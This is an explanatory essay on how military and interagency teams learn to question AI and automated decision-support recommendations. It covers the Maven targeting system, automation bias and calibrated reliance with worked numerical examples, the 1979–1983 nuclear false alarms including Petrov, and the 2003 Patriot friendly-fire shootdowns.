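# Challenging AI Recommendations in Military and Interagency Teams Before a Crisis

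## What it means to question a machine's recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gathers or analyses information and may recommend an action. Armed forces and governments now use such systems to propose targets, intelligence judgements and courses of action. The people and the software form a human-machine team, in which they share one task and the people make the final decision. Questioning a recommendation means checking it against something other than the software's own output before accepting it, and rejecting it if it fails the check.

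An emergency leaves little time to learn how to question a machine's recommendation, so people mostly have to learn beforehand, through pre-crisis practice. Pre-crisis practice means the training, procedures and daily habits that an organisation establishes in ordinary times for use in an emergency.

### From raw data to an approved strike

The best-documented military example is the Maven Smart System, a platform Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the research institute CSIS.

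In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The platform can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models search the video and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and a person reviews the label. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the weapons or aircraft that could strike the target. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one and orders the strike from the same screen. Once a human approves, the Army's version automatically sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting*. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the public how an object on the map becomes a detection, describing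 the steps as "left click, right click, left click" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*).

The software is one part of a longer staff process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six steps. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units. US policy requires humans to select every target, but most people in this chain work from what the previous step produced. If the database describes a building wrongly, the weapons specialist and the lawyer can both do their jobs well and still pass the mistake along.

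The ranking also limits what people consider before they decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, imagine an analyst who receives a ranked target list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already nearby. The new option has a larger blast radius, and the commander and a military lawyer must weigh that against letting the target escape. They won't discuss a target that the software ranked too low to notice, or a report that it discounted, unless somebody goes looking for it.

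### Why approval is weak evidence of checking

A log entry may read "approved" whether an officer compared the recommendation with a recent image and found that they matched, or just clicked. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose account of Maven appears on longform.social, describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came to accept the system, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target.

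Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports an ultimate goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. In exercises, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps ran its Maven targeting cell with roughly 20 people, while a comparable cell in the 2003 Iraq war had more than 2,000. If those 20 people divided the 1,000 decisions equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to look at an image but hardly enough to ask another agency how old it is.

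Software of this kind could in principle make double-checking easier by putting the sources in one place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that it may have the opposite effect if staff believe that the system "already cross-checks everything". The European Union's data protection supervisor similarly argues that, for automated decisions in general, adding a human to the process is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

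The approval rate also does not show whether a team is questioning recommendations. A team that approves 99% of them may have excellent software or inattentive staff. Finding out which requires someone who knows the right answer in advance. One method is the planted error, a known wrong output or test item that an organisation puts into ordinary work to see whether people catch it.

### Trusting too much and trusting too little

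Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when pilots shut down a healthy engine because they are following an automated checklist. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude with the altimeter in plain view. Omission errors never reach an approval screen, so a review that begins only when a recommendation appears cannot catch them.

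In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who see it and defer to the machine anyway. A rule that makes officers open the latest image may help those who would otherwise not have looked, but it does little for those who have studied the image and concluded that the software must be right.

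The same paper restricts the term "automation bias" to cases where the operator had access to contrary evidence, and excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Its example is Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of potential targets, which analysts sometimes approved within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if those analysts had no time to verify anything, wrongful use of the system was to blame, not automation bias. This definition is stricter than most, but it is useful because it keeps commanders from blaming an operator's psychology for errors caused by a workload the commanders set.

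Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links it to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A busy watch officer with a reliable machine is therefore prone to complacency.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine recommendation that is right or distrusting a system more than its record warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, list both this and automation bias as concerns for armed forces that adopt these tools. Algorithm aversion often begins when people see a system make a mistake and then discount it even where it outperforms them. It can also be the more common error. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with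 AI assistants, teams failed to take up correct AI help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases and a quiz is a mild setting, so the gap is weak evidence about combat. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes a military case where deference is plainly correct. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the climb better than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely.

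Calibrated reliance lies between the two errors. It means following a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Many researchers call this appropriate reliance. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who simply comply with every recommendation from an accurate system will score well even if they cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong.

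Every recommendation that reaches a person ends in one of four ways:

| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Correct adherence: the team gains from the machine | Detrimental override: the team loses a good recommendation |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: a commission error | Corrective override: the person stops a machine error |

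An experiment on used-car prices shows why all four cells need counting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues gave 240 people advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only its overall verdict followed 69.8% of the correct advice and overrode 41.9% of the wrong advice. Because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, about two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice. Their accuracy works out to about 63%, and they would have scored 75% by agreeing every time.

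Other participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. They followed more of the correct advice (74.7%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.8%), so they agreed more without getting better at spotting errors. The change occurred when the two assessments matched, even though both came from the same model and the researchers had arranged for a match to carry no information about correctness. Pricing cars online is very different from working in a targeting cell, but an officer who sees several feeds point to the same building could make the same mistake if all of them rest on one old database entry.

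### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones (10) and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones (49). Of the 941 recommendations that go ahead, 10 are wrong, or about 1.1%, compared with 2% without her review.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. She rejects 4.9 good recommendations for every error she stops, so her review prevents more harm than it causes if acting on a wrong recommendation is more than 4.9 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Most people would put the ratio far higher for a strike that might hit civilians. But rejecting a good recommendation to shoot down an incoming missile may mean losing a ship. A rejection also does less harm if it only sends the recommendation back for a second look and there is time for one.

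Now suppose that haste lowers the share of wrong recommendations she catches to 20%, while she still rejects 5% of the right ones. She stops 4 errors, misses 16, and rejects 49 good recommendations. Her review is now worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than 12 times as much harm as losing a good one. The errors she misses have risen by 60%, but her supervisor may not notice because her total rejections have only fallen from 59 to 53.

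Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse such reviewers with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. They distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, the general readiness to reject. In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The careful reviewer has a d′ of z(0.50) − z(0.05), or about 1.64. The other rows marked 1.64 below keep her d′ fixed and vary her readiness to reject.

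| Invented reviewer | Wrong ones stopped, of 20 | Right ones lost, of 980 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 49 | 1.64 |
| Hurried, and judging less well | 4 | 49 | 0.80 |
| Hurried, judging as well but readier to approve | 4 | 6 | 1.64 |
| Suspicious of everything | 19 | 490 | 1.64 |

Ordering the careful reviewer to doubt the machine more would push her towards the bottom row. She would stop 9 more errors but also reject 441 more good recommendations, bringing her total to half of all the good ones. Her colleagues would then probably start working around her.

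Selective questioning does better because it puts the effort where errors are likely. Suppose that 15 of the 20 errors fall among 115 recommendations that rest on old imagery. The reviewer examines only those 115, closely enough to catch 80% of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects 10% of the right ones. She stops 12 errors and loses 10 good recommendations, an improvement on both counts. But somebody must know beforehand where the errors cluster, and the reviewer misses the 5 errors among the other 885 recommendations.

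### What an organisation can change beforehand

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) traces over-reliance to the user, the technical design and the organisation. Engineers and contractors largely control the design. Kahn observes that armed forces have more control over the other two than most employers do, because they can set the training, doctrine and procedures of the people who use the system. Four things can be changed before a crisis.

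Individual training changes what each person knows and can do. In 2026, US Army instructors were developing an eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate Maven, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. Eight hours is enough to teach soldiers to use the interface, but learning when to doubt its recommendations depends on encountering wrong ones in training and finding out afterwards which they were.

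A written procedure sets out what must happen no matter who is on shift, such as getting a second source before any strike near a civilian building. It does not depend on one officer's alertness, though tired staff can complete the steps without really checking anything.

An organisation can also set up a standing challenge function, as some scholars propose. This is a person, unit or procedure assigned to question assumptions and recommendations before a decision. One form is a red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment to expose its weaknesses. The people who do this work need access to the underlying evidence while the decision is still open.

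Leaders' behaviour also matters, especially when a challenge turns out to be mistaken. Even the careful reviewer in the example was wrong in 49 of her 59 rejections. A commander who reprimands officers for holding up good recommendations will reprimand competent reviewers for most of their challenges, and can expect them to make fewer.

An organisation can rehearse all of this in calm conditions, but it is much less certain that the habits will hold when time is short, the workload is heavy and the machine has nearly always been right. Evidence on this comes from missile warning centres, air defence crews, airline cockpits, laboratory experiments, a study of West Point cadets, government challenge bodies, AI-supported military staffs and the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

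## False alarms in nuclear missile warning, 1979 to 1983

By the late 1970s the United States relied on computers to warn its commanders of a Soviet missile attack. The main computers were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, at the command post of NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command. Several times in 1979 and 1980, these computers or equipment attached to them falsely reported attacks. A Soviet satellite system did the same in 1983. Officers on both sides decided within minutes that the reports were false. Declassified memoranda and two official inquiries document how the Americans did so, but the account of the Soviet case comes largely from what one officer said years later.

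### How the US command posts checked a warning

A land-based Soviet missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore could arrive much sooner. Four command posts assessed any sign of a launch: NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and the Pentagon's backup centre in Maryland.

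US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the missile warning system in 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a two-step check. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and some minutes later ground radars tracked the missile itself. This is called dual phenomenology. The two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, so something that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

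Suppose that the satellites and the radars each give one false indication every 100 days, lasting ten minutes, and that these errors are independent. The two will overlap at a rate of (1/100) × (1/100) × (20/1,440) per day, or about once in 2,000 years. But if both feeds pass through one computer that falsely shows an attack on both once in ten years, that computer will cause false agreement about 200 times as often as coincidence does. Officers therefore need a way to see the sensor data without going through the shared computer.

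Warning satellites and Pave Paws, a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four American command posts. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so a duty officer at SAC could compare that analysis with the direct data. But SAC and the Pentagon received data from the other radars only through NORAD.

When the data looked threatening or merely ambiguous, the command posts held a conference. There were three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often each occurred:

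| Conference | Who took part | Held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people as well, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | None |

The lowest-level conference met about four times a day in 1979 and twelve times a day in the first half of 1980. Most of these conferences dealt with harmless events or changes to the sensors, but every few days the officers had to decide whether a possible threat to North America was real. Doubting a display was a routine part of their work, and they already knew whom to call and what to compare.

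On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with "high confidence" that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon duty officer considered a more urgent call that would have brought in Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and the defence secretary. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), Brzezinski's military assistant, described the alarm to him the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*.

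Odom found it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat its high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris. This kind of confidence level meant that the equipment was tracking something, but officers still had to establish what it was.

SAC began protecting its bombers before the answer came. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown (1980) explained to Carter that the bombers now stood on the ground instead of flying round the clock, so SAC had to raise their alert status on any missile warning, however unlikely. Crews often practised starting their engines, and SAC could order them to stop. The system accepted many false alarms for a minor, reversible step but required far more evidence for an irreversible one. Raising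 the alert still carried some risk, because Soviet officers might have seen it and alerted their own forces.

### Test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. It corrects press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

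The fullest account of the response is Brown's report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the display was false, so they began the alerting and verification steps for a mass raid. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had direct feeds from the sensors, noticed things that could not have been present in a real attack. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200 in flight. A threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes.

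By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went to the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any US nuclear force. He reported within two weeks of the event and had full access to the commands, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

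The best-known story about this alarm is less reliable. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200, and was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates heard this from Brzezinski. Three calls are hard to fit into a six-minute alarm, and the time of night fits the June 1980 alarm at least as well.

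NORAD officials told Hart that they had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but that the request had failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

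Before that centre opened, Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Test data entered the live system twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, a radar that was still being tested treated a simulated target as real. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real. No forces reacted in either case. NORAD had notified all users of the second test 72 hours ahead and kept an open voice line to them, so they learned of the mistake at once. Planting errors in live work to train staff carries the same risk, and anyone who does it needs a way to tell everyone immediately which data are false.

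### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, the display showed many more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines within two minutes of the first indication.

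Brown described the sequence to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The missile count at SAC rose from 2 to 200. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by a different radar network. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon after, 220 land-based missiles that had all "already impacted". The Pentagon had received no direct sensor warning of any of them.

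Hart and Goldwater found that the officers gave three reasons for rejecting the data. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any order that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Brown said the officers needed two to three minutes to reject the data, but SAC did not end its alert until 33 minutes after the first display.

The cause was a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared NORAD's messages to other command posts. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent these posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The sensors and NORAD's main computer were working correctly. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear, which helped its officers rule out an attack. But the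 officers had no display of what NORAD was sending to the other command posts, so they could not see why SAC was alarmed.

The procedure itself also triggered military activity. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. The rules for such a conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

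NORAD then installed software to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration to find the source. On 6 June the fault came back and the new software failed to stop it. SAC started its bombers' engines again and stood down after 17 minutes. GAO lists this as another threat assessment conference, but a White House memorandum written the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the response below that level.

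### What the inquiries found and changed

NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It added a screen showing its outgoing messages, and software that compared each one with its input data. NORAD's commander now had to release every warning. A NORAD talking paper from July 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that SAC would now hold its bombers until NORAD expressed at least medium confidence in the warning or the sensors reported an attack directly. A permanently open voice line also connected all the command posts.

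GAO traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. It also found wider problems in the computer programme behind them, which was five years late. Eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had shared the work, and the military had required NORAD to use standard computers that did not meet its needs. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticisms, the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that defence officials kept blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes when the design of the command system was at fault. The record supports him on the June alarms, because NORAD sent an imitation attack message all day without checking its contents, so a single broken part could cause a false warning of attack.

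The inquiries disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, since many steps by senior leaders lay between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be true, because SAC reacted prematurely but the later steps kept that reaction from leading to an attack.

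Senators Hart and Goldwater were less comfortable about the risk that officers would dismiss a real attack. They noted "an air of confusion" on 3 June after the officers had rejected the data and while everyone looked for its source. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. They also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every case, and asked whether controllers had enough training to balance the checklist against their own judgement. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real warning.

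### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tensions were high. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing a nuclear exercise, as *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts.

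The satellites signaled one American missile and then four more, according to Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. Petrov later described about 15 seconds of shock. The computer had already automatically alerted the general staff, and he had to tell his superiors whether the alert was genuine. He reported a false alarm, and later recalled deciding in less than five minutes (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*).

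Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He thought five missiles made no sense as the opening of a nuclear war, and he distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar showed no missiles, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes, but it could only have detected them some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first and became stronger with every minute. The Americans in 1979 and 1980 were better placed because they could look at the satellite data directly and see that the satellites had detected no launch, whereas in Petrov's case the satellites themselves were wrong.

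His distrust of the system came from experience that few duty officers had. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs and also worked regular 12-hour shifts. The system had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. An officer who knew only how to operate the console might have had much less reason to doubt the system.

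The account of what Petrov thought comes from Petrov himself, mainly in interviews he gave from the late 1990s onwards. He told TIME, in an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. By that account, he was weighing the consequences as much as the evidence. The technical cause is better supported. Forden and colleagues did their own analysis and concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the satellite's false alarm.

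The popular claim that Petrov saved the world goes further than the evidence, and he said in 2004 that foreigners exaggerated his heroism (Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*). The claim assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched as soon as they received a warning. But the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards, so if Petrov had mistakenly reported an attack, officials above him would still have had to decide how to respond.

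Stanislav Petrov's superiors praised him, then questioned him, and finally reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook during the alarm. Other officers could reasonably have concluded that correctly doubting the warning system would not protect them from punishment.

The US procedure depended less on any one person. On 3 June 1980, SAC's staff doubted their screen and called NORAD, NORAD's staff checked different screens, and the Pentagon compared both with its own. If one of those officers had panicked, the others would still have had the evidence and a line on which to object. Petrov had staff and superiors, but the judgement that the alarm was false was largely his, and a different officer might have reported an attack. The US procedure still needed officers with enough judgement to notice that the numbers were absurd, and people can keep following a procedure after its steps stop making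 sense, as the late takeoff in the Pacific showed.

### How far the lesson holds

Because all of these alarms were false, the officers' record looks better than the evidence allows. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America. An officer who dismissed all 147 threats without looking would have been right every time. Nobody knows how often the actual officers would have dismissed a warning of a real attack, because they never faced one. The evidence that they were good at telling real warnings from false ones is what they checked and how quickly they checked it.

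The alarms were also easier to recognise as false in some ways. Random 2s produced impossible patterns, and working satellites and radars did not detect the missiles in the 1979 simulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officers were sceptical from the start because tension was low in November 1979. Tension was higher in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and higher still in 1983, but the two countries were not in an open confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in either case. Sagan argues that a false alarm during a crisis, or during a Soviet missile test, could have led to a more dangerous response.

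The second of those came on the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, when the Soviet Union launched several submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One missile's possible track covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that NORAD and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference and ended it after five minutes, when they established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's command aircraft was rolling. If the chip had failed that night instead of in June, officers would have had real launches on their sensors as well as false numbers on their screens, and the quickest of their three checks, whether the sensors showed any launches, would not have exposed the error.

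Frequent practice may also dull attention. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". No inquiry compared officers who had sat through hundreds of conferences with those who had not. The daily conferences plausibly kept officers' skills fresh, but the record does not show how much this practice helped them apart from their direct sensor feeds.

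### AI in nuclear warning

Published policy on AI in nuclear command mostly concerns who decides. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither commitment specifies how officers should confirm a warning that AI has processed.

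People made every decision in 1979 and 1980 as well, and the problem was the information they received. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches an assessment, so they cannot be certain it is correct. The officers at SAC did not know about the chip either, but they could reject its output because they also had the sensor data and knew what a real attack should look like.

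AI could weaken both of those checks. If one model combined the satellite and radar data into a single estimate of an attack, officers might no longer see when the two disagreed. If separate displays all drew on that model, their agreement would add no information, much as the matching assessments added none in the used-car experiment. A model trained on realistic attack data might also make mistakes that looked far more like an attack than 220 missiles that had already landed. A confirmation rule for such a system would have to require at least one sensor reading that the model had not processed, and people who still knew how to interpret it.

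## Air defence crews: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot batteries in 2003

The officers who dismissed false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 had minutes to think, and they could compare separate sensor feeds and call other command posts. Air defence crews usually have less time and fewer ways to check a warning, and they fire the weapons themselves. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft after the Patriot system mistook both for missiles. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, while accurate data in their combat system, Aegis, contradicted what they believed.

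### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station in a van, where two people run the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates the batteries, and the Air Force controls the airspace above them. When the radar picks up an object, the software classifies it, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

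John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more cluttered airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

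Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. People cannot work through the steps of such an engagement fast enough, so crews switched to automatic mode. Some reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came away confident and kept using the mode. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect. He writes that the Army then cut its crews' experience level and training. According to Kahn and colleagues, by 2002 an Army manual made automatic engagement the default because crews have so little time to decide about a ballistic missile.

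### The shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The rules let crews fire at such missiles in self-defence, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) quotes a British Ministry of Defence inquiry that gave about one minute. The two figures may measure different intervals. A crew might be able to call battalion headquarters in a minute, but in ten seconds it can do little more than accept or reject the classification.

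Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrongly identified track. According to Hawley, Patriot was in automatic mode during the later F/A-18 shootdown, so Kahn and colleagues are presumably describing the Tornado shootdown. If so, the Patriot crew could have rejected the wrong identification of the Tornado but confirmed it.

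After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

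The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot died.

The commanders' precaution failed because the order that readied the launchers also allowed them to fire. In 1980, Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines and then shut them off, but Patriot crews had no similar chance to stop between getting ready and firing. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered that recommendation hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

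### How rare errors became 18% of firings

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the 2003 campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Ding gives a higher figure, three of 12, because he includes a case in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The pilot made that mistake, so 18% is the better measure of Patriot's own errors.

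Even 18% is a poor guide to how often the software misclassified a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights against nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Suppose a system misclassifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights it will produce about four false missile tracks alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile tracks will be false even though it classifies 99.99% of friendly flights correctly. A crew that has heard only the 99.99% figure will trust the system too much when it reports a missile.

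The same crews made no omission errors against missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missile engagements are often too short for crews to ask, so Hawley thinks the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, crews would have had to hold fire even when the system was right. The order therefore built algorithm aversion into the rules. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

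### What the crews had been taught

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigation reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

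The team found an organisation that prized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not include this in crew training or procedures. Crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. They could hardly have practised adjusting their reliance on the system, because nobody had told them when it was likely to be wrong.

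The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. Instructors taught the air battle as a fixed sequence of steps, much like setting up the equipment. Evaluators checked whether crews could perform the sequence, and crews and commanders took a good score as proof that the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to post inexperienced people to the key positions in the control stations.

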